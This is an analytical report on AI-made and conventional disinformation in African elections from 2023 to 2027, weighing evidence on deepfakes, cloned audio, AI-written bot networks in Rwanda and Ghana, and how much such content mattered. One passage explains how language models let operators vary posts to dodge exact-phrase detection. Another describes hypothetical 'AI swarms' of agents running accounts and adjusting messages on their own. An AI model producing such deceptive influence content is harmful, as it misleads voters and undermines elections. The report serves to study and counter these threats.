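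TechCabal also cites European Union observers, who identified 946 accounts dedicated to promoting parties and candidates. These accounts were more active than the candidates' own. Both paid influencers and volunteers ran such accounts, and TechCabal does not distinguish between them in the total.

### DR Congo's election in December 2023

CfA also monitored the Democratic Republic of Congo's election that December. In the Daily Maverick guide, CfA says it flagged campaigns to undermine the electoral commission's credibility and its ability to run a fair vote, and that candidates from several parties used hashtags to spread misinformation about opponents. The copied posts about Moïse Katumbi's blocked donations are a separate case, and most of the people running those accounts were inside the country.

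CfA doesn't mention AI in any of this. It also doesn't say how many posts or accounts were involved in the campaigns against the commission, and it quotes none of the claims, so outsiders can't judge how many were false. That matters because some accusations against electoral commissions are true. HumAngle notes that the BBC and the newspaper Premium Times found that the declared result in Nigeria's Rivers state differed from the uploaded polling data.

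CfA says the false information led to widespread scepticism online, but voters may have had other reasons for doubt. The Carter Center, which observed the Congolese election, reported a different kind of disinformation, which was falsely attributed to its observers. It does not mention AI either.

### Did AI matter in 2023?

Africa Check's *AI-powered disinformation* reports that the disinformation researcher Jean le Roux thought cheap fakes were the bigger problem for the time being. One of the article's examples is a March 2023 video in which South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, seems to announce drastic energy measures. The video was unconvincing, but it went viral.

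Nigeria's election supports this view. BBC's *Nigerian elections 2023* (2023) debunked old clips of ballot-stuffing, a copy of the electoral commission's results website and invented results. None of these cases involved AI. A well-known musician shared another story, that 1.5 million Chadians were coming to vote in 100 trucks, even though this would mean 15,000 people per truck.

Platforms helped spread such material whether or not it was made with AI. The Integrity Institute's *2023 Nigerian Election Misinformation Amplification Analysis* found that Facebook and Twitter both amplified misinformation, Twitter far more. Platforms were particularly weak on audio. Okolo (2024) lists the lack of audio moderation among the loopholes in their safeguards, and CDD found disinformation rampant in Twitter's live audio discussions. When CDD staff reported false posts as ordinary users, Meta, Twitter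 and YouTube did not reply.

Ajakaiye agrees that cheap fakes were more common but argues that deepfakes had more effect on public debate. The main example is the Atiku recording, which went viral within hours of the vote. It confirmed what many Nigerians already believed about their politicians, so few listeners questioned the clumsy dialogue.

That is a good argument against judging by numbers alone, but the recording is a poor example of what AI can do. If Shibayan and CDD are right about the splicing, the campaign's most damaging "deepfake" was a cheap fake, and its success supports le Roux's argument. The celebrity videos are better evidence that people used AI, but nobody measured whether they helped Obi, who came third.

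It is also unclear whether any online campaign decided the election. Tinubu won even though he posted less than his main rivals. ODI, a London think tank, saw little evidence that online activity in Africa had translated into election results. Badmus Bukola, a PDP member, disagreed and told TechCabal that underrating social media accounted for 30% of the party's defeat, but did not explain where the number came from.

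## Elections from 2024 to 2026: how much was made with AI and what it did

CfA's analysts have worked on AI-made content since 2024, but the documented case concerns propaganda in the press rather than an election. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* reports that CfA's analysts verified OpenAI's discovery that someone had used its chatbot ChatGPT to write pro-Russian articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an analyst who does not exist. One of South Africa's largest media groups published the articles as serious analysis, and other African outlets and the news site MSN also carried them.

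OpenAI had an advantage here because it can see what people type into ChatGPT, while outsiders see only the finished article.

It is unclear whether CfA or PesaCheck, whose labels do not single out AI, counted the AI fakes in any election from 2024 to 2026. The counts and shares below come from other organisations.

### How much of the false content was AI-made?

The best available estimate of AI's share of fake election content comes from South Africa's national election of May 2024. In *Testing the fault lines*, Finlay, Makena and colleagues (2024) collected the 21 fake items that Africa Check had debunked over 72 days around the vote and classed two of them, just under 10%, as AI-made. In one video, Joe Biden appeared to threaten sanctions if the ruling African National Congress (ANC) won. In the other, Donald Trump appeared to urge South Africans to vote for the MK Party, newly formed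 under former president Jacob Zuma.

Even a count of two is debatable. Africa Check's headline calls the Trump video "doctored", and the study refers to both clips as "shallow fakes", a term other observers reserve for fakes made without AI. The sample also includes a recording in isiZulu of a man who claims to be Bheki Mtolo, an ANC official, and says he wants to poison old women who voted for MK. The study lists it as a fake voice recording, separately from the AI items. Depending on how the Trump video and the Mtolo recording were made, the AI total could be one, two or three, a share of 5% to 14%.

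Most of the other fakes were simple. Eight used real images or footage with a false description. In one case, posts claimed that a video of officials collecting special votes showed ballot-stuffing. Six borrowed a logo, a letterhead or the look of a news outlet. One message told voters to bring their own black pens because the ink in the official ones would evaporate.

The study also covers three other elections but has no AI category for them, which is not the same as finding no AI.

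| Election | Fake items | Classed as AI-made | Used impersonation or borrowed branding |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa 2024 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| Kenya 2022 | 34 or 36 | No category | 27 |
| Nigeria 2023 | 48 or 49 | No category | 13 |
| Senegal 2024 | 11 | No category | 4 |

(The study gives two different totals for Kenya and for Nigeria.)

Africa Check's staff believed they had caught most of the fake content in South Africa, but they, or at least the study's sample, missed some AI items. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Disinformation Wars* counts at least four fake videos in that election, including one of the rapper Eminem endorsing the Economic Freedom Fighters. The Eminem video can't be in the sample, because every false endorsement there favoured MK. The study's account of Nigeria omits the Atiku recording, although it circulated in the middle of the sample period. In Senegal, a viral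 video supposedly showing Bassirou Diomaye Faye, who won the presidency, was AI-translated footage of another politician, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. That video is not among the study's 11 items.

Such omissions can skew the share, and AI fakes can easily go unnoticed in closed groups. In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) studied 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups with 6,283 users. Gondwe lists deepfakes, emotional manipulation and the groups' ideological make-up among the things that helped false stories spread. This suggests a larger role for AI than the Africa Check sample does, but it doesn't measure AI's share. Politically active groups are also not typical of South African WhatsApp, and Gondwe relied on an AI tool to help verify the messages.

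Other research points towards a limited role for AI. *Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections* covers the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Its main examples are rumours and paid posts. Congolese voters heard that biometric registration would reveal whether they had HIV, and South African parties or their allies used paid "nano-influencers", people with small but loyal followings.

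### AI-written posts in Rwanda and Ghana

Fact-checkers' archives are a poor source for finding AI-written text. A post praising the president is usually an opinion, so fact-checkers don't debunk it, even if AI has produced thousands of copies. Such text could be the most common political use of AI in a country and still not appear in a study like that of Finlay and colleagues.

Before Rwanda's July 2024 election, researchers at Clemson University in the United States identified a network of 464 accounts that supported President Paul Kagame and had posted over 650,000 messages. According to the researchers' article on allAfrica, such operations promote material that suits them and "demote" other discussions by flooding them with unrelated posts. A Rwandan who searched for a critical hashtag might have to scroll past hundreds of these posts to find any criticism.

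Investigators caught most earlier networks through "copy-pasta", identical text like that of the Katumbi posts in Congo. With a language model, an operator can easily produce fifty versions of one message and give each account a different one, so a search for an exact phrase finds only one post. Investigators must then rely on other signs, such as timing, which take more work to compare.

Two findings from Ghana's election on 7 December 2024 concern AI-written text supporting Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found a network of 171 accounts. Press Council's *Ghana’s valiant fight against disinformation on digital battlefield* describes what may be the same network. Its accounts on X had AI-generated profile photos and generic names, posted on a careful schedule, and used hashtags such as #BawumiaForPresident and #IncompetentMahama, the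 latter aimed at the opposition leader John Mahama.

The other operation centred on a website and social media brand called Empowering Ghana. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles as well as comments as short as four words. Accounts posted the comments under Empowering Ghana's own posts on Instagram and X so that the brand seemed to have an audience. Some of those accounts had no profile picture and others had pictures copied from the internet, unlike the accounts with AI-generated faces that the Press Council describes. Both operations favoured Bawumia, but that doesn't show the same people ran them.

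The figures for Rwanda and Ghana measure how much content was produced, not how much attention it received. The apparent bot in Nigeria's 2023 elections posted heavily but reached few people, and a network that mostly replies to itself may reach even fewer. OpenAI warns that assessing the impact of the Ghanaian operation requires particular care. Likes and comments would be misleading evidence because the comments were part of the operation.

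On 5 December, two days before Ghana's vote, fact-checkers also published verdicts that two recordings were AI-generated. Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio claiming Bawumia described Ghanaians as gullible AI-generated* (2024) covers a TikTok clip in which a voice presented as Bawumia's calls voters weak-minded and tells supporters to win them over with more promises. Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio alleging Mahama advocated lying to electorates AI-generated* (2024) covers a similar attack on Bawumia's opponent, Mahama. The fact-checkers compared the Bawumia clip with verified speeches and found significant discrepancies. These are good evidence that the clip is fake but somewhat weaker evidence of voice cloning, because an impersonator would also sound different.

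### Cheaper fakes in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, making a convincing fake took little money or skill. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Tom Gshlain of the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, a South African monitoring group, who said the week before South Africa's municipal elections in November that faking anyone saying anything could cost less than a mobile data bundle. His group had found AI-made videos, posts and party scorecards on Facebook, X and TikTok. One AI video showed Nelson Mandela advising voters against the ANC. The group named six commonly used tools but didn't say how many fakes it found, so the 2026 vote can't be compared with the 2024 figure of two in 21.

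The newer videos can also show events that never happened. After Tanzania's violent election of October 2025, a clip spread of police officers apparently protesting against President Samia Suluhu Hassan. Africa Check found signs that AI may have generated it. In 2022, anyone faking this scene would probably have had to relabel an old clip of a protest elsewhere, which a reverse image search might have found. A generated scene, like a cloned voice, has no original to find, so fact-checkers must look for visual mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves.

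Crowds are another common subject of AI images. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025) reports that parties, including the opposition Social Democratic Front, used such images to fake large turnouts at their events. The entry is weak evidence because its summary is marked as AI-generated, but fact-checkers in Nigeria have described the same tactic.

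Women in politics are a particular target. Nyamwire and Iyer of Pollicy, a Ugandan civic-technology organisation, examine deepfake campaigns in Uganda, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Tanzania in *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation* (2026). Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026) reports deepfakes and AI images of women who stood in Uganda's January election.

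This kind of abuse of women candidates predates AI tools. Before the 2023 election for governor of Lagos, posts falsely identified a woman photographed smoking a water pipe as Islamiyat Oyefusi, the Labour Party's candidate for deputy governor. *Tackling Disinformation* reports sexist attacks on women candidates in all four elections it covers. With AI, an attacker can put the candidate's own face in the picture instead of finding a photograph of someone who looks like her.

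Much of this harm would not appear in election results, because it may affect who is willing to stand for office or speak publicly. In sessions with 40 media students in four countries, Finlay and colleagues heard that women avoided posting about politics partly for fear of cyberbullying. The group was small, and the students were not talking about deepfakes in particular.

### How many people saw the fakes?

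View counts exist for a few well-known items. A video with AI-generated audio, in which Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, seems to back his rival Robert Kyagulanyi, had over 150,000 views, according to Africa Check's *Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni Did Not Pledge Support for Opposition Leader*. The premature victory broadcast by William Ruto's strategist in 2022, which used no AI, drew more than twice as many views.

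The largest figure comes from outside an election. In late 2024, a TikTok video falsely announced a coup in Côte d'Ivoire. By mid-November it had 5.9 million views and 35,000 shares, according to ADF's *Russian Disinformation Targets Côte d’Ivoire* (2024). The video paired clips of security forces and police vehicles with an urgent AI-generated voice-over. A human narrator could have read the same script, so it is hard to attribute the size of the audience to AI.

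View counts do not show how many people saw a fake, and people who share one do not always believe it. The students told Finlay and colleagues that they might forward a false election story because it was funny or because it concerned their family's safety. A journalist quoted by ADF saw comments from viewers who had believed the coup video, but only a small and unusual part of an audience comments.

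Limited internet access also reduces exposure. In 2022, 75% of South Africans used the internet, compared with 41% of Kenyans and 35% of Nigerians. The German broadcaster DW notes that many Africans cannot afford to get online. Some people who are offline will still hear false stories from neighbours. A fact-checker interviewed for *Testing the fault lines* suspected that disinformation had some of its strongest effects through word of mouth, and hardly anyone has studied it.

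### Do deepfakes keep incumbents in power?

The Institute for Security Studies argues in *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* that regimes increasingly rely on AI forgeries to inflate their popularity and drown out scrutiny. It quotes a fact-checker who describes videos of military leaders, in uniform or surrounded by crowds, as "made to look like moments of destiny". The Mail & Guardian reports that AI videos have helped Mali's junta in a similar way.

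Rwanda is the strongest electoral example. Kagame won more than 99% of the vote, so the network is very unlikely to have been meant to win over undecided voters. Its purpose was more plausibly to drown out critics. AI is well suited to this because it can produce large amounts of varied text for almost no money. An opposition group could buy the same software, but it could not also arrest people who respond, as a government can.

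Evidence from competitive elections supports the theory less. In Ghana, the ruling party's candidate, Bawumia, lost despite AI-written support from at least one operation. In South Africa, the two AI videos in the Africa Check sample attacked the governing ANC or promoted a party that was taking its votes. In Cameroon, the opposition also faked crowds.

An older objection is that the fakes would have worked without AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring 2025), a review of more than 100 cases for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, cites a study of 78 election deepfakes by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose title says political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The small South African sample of false election claims fits that view. The 650,000 Rwandan messages fit it less well, because paying people to write that many without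 repeating themselves would have been slow and costly. The case that AI helps incumbents therefore rests more on bulk text than on deepfakes, despite the article's title.

### Votes and trust

Researchers can't tell from these counts whether a fake changed anyone's vote. They would need to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who didn't, and platforms rarely give outsiders the data. Allen and Nehring write that empirical knowledge of AI disinformation and its effects "remains scarce". They also think observers underestimated its impact in many African countries in 2024, but their review includes no new data that could measure it.

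Election results are weak evidence of what the fakes did. The ANC fell to 40% of the vote in 2024 and lost its majority, an outcome the fakes had encouraged. But people already expected that result, and Zuma's party had split the ANC's support. Bawumia's defeat doesn't prove that the networks supporting him were useless, since he might have lost by more without them.

Any effect of AI on trust in electoral commissions is just as hard to establish, because trust was already low. Finlay and colleagues cite surveys by Afrobarometer, a pan-African polling network, in which 76% of Nigerians, 64% of South Africans, 58% of Senegalese and 53% of Kenyans had little or no trust in their electoral commission. In 2023, Nigeria's commission gave people reasons for doubt unrelated to AI, including failing to upload full results before it announced a winner.

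There is some evidence that people now use AI as an excuse. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a DW report, Akintunde Babatunde, who heads a Nigerian journalism centre, describes a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. If the clips are genuine, this is an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. The article does not report that anyone believed the lawmaker or that the denial saved any votes.

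Ordinary users can create the same doubt without a politician's help. In November 2026, posts claimed that photographs and video of President Ruto opening a housing project in Eldoret were AI-generated. *Photos and Video of Kenya's Eldoret Affordable Housing Project Are Real* (Kamau, 2026) used footage from several media outlets to show that the event had taken place. This reverses the liar's dividend, because the false claim hurt the politician instead of protecting him. One widely viewed post also complained that the swimming pool was unfinished and claimed that officials had held the launch at night to hide this.

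### Preparing for 2027

Nigeria votes in early 2027, with Bola Tinubu, Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi all running again. The first AI dispute of the campaign concerns the electoral roll. According to the DW report on allAfrica, the preliminary register contained portraits with exaggerated facial features that people believed were AI-generated, as well as duplicate names and voters who had died. Duplicates and dead voters can end up on a register without AI, and the commission was still investigating in late November. An invented voter would be more serious than most deepfakes, because someone might use the fake registration to cast a ballot without having to persuade anyone.

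The commission's chair, Joash Amupitan, has announced a unit to detect deepfakes and monitor other AI threats. Nigerian fact-checkers already report parties using inflated crowds to suggest support. Participants at a media lecture in September also warned of AI-made election results, according to allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026). The invented Lagos results of 2023 began as a typed tweet, so an AI-image detector would not have stopped them. Publishing the real results quickly would do more than such a detector to counter false ones.

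South Africa's electoral commission has instead focused on getting fakes removed. Before the 2026 municipal vote, it renewed an agreement with Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok that gives it direct access to the platforms. This works for any kind of fake, whether or not it was made with AI, but is of little use in private WhatsApp groups.

Kenya's election follows in August 2027. In *Propaganda machine*, published in the Nairobi newspaper The Standard, Odongo warns that bots, deepfakes and coordinated campaigns are exposing gaps in the country's preparations. A more advanced threat is the "AI swarm", a group of AI agents that run accounts, watch how people respond and adjust their messages without an operator directing each step. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are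 running influence operations at scale, though the parts needed to build them are getting cheaper and easier to obtain.

Researchers could also use Kenya's 2027 election to make a rough before-and-after comparison, which has been missing so far. Finlay and colleagues collected the fakes that Africa Check debunked between 14 July and 24 August 2022. Someone could repeat that search of Africa Check's archive for the same weeks of 2027 and add a category for AI.
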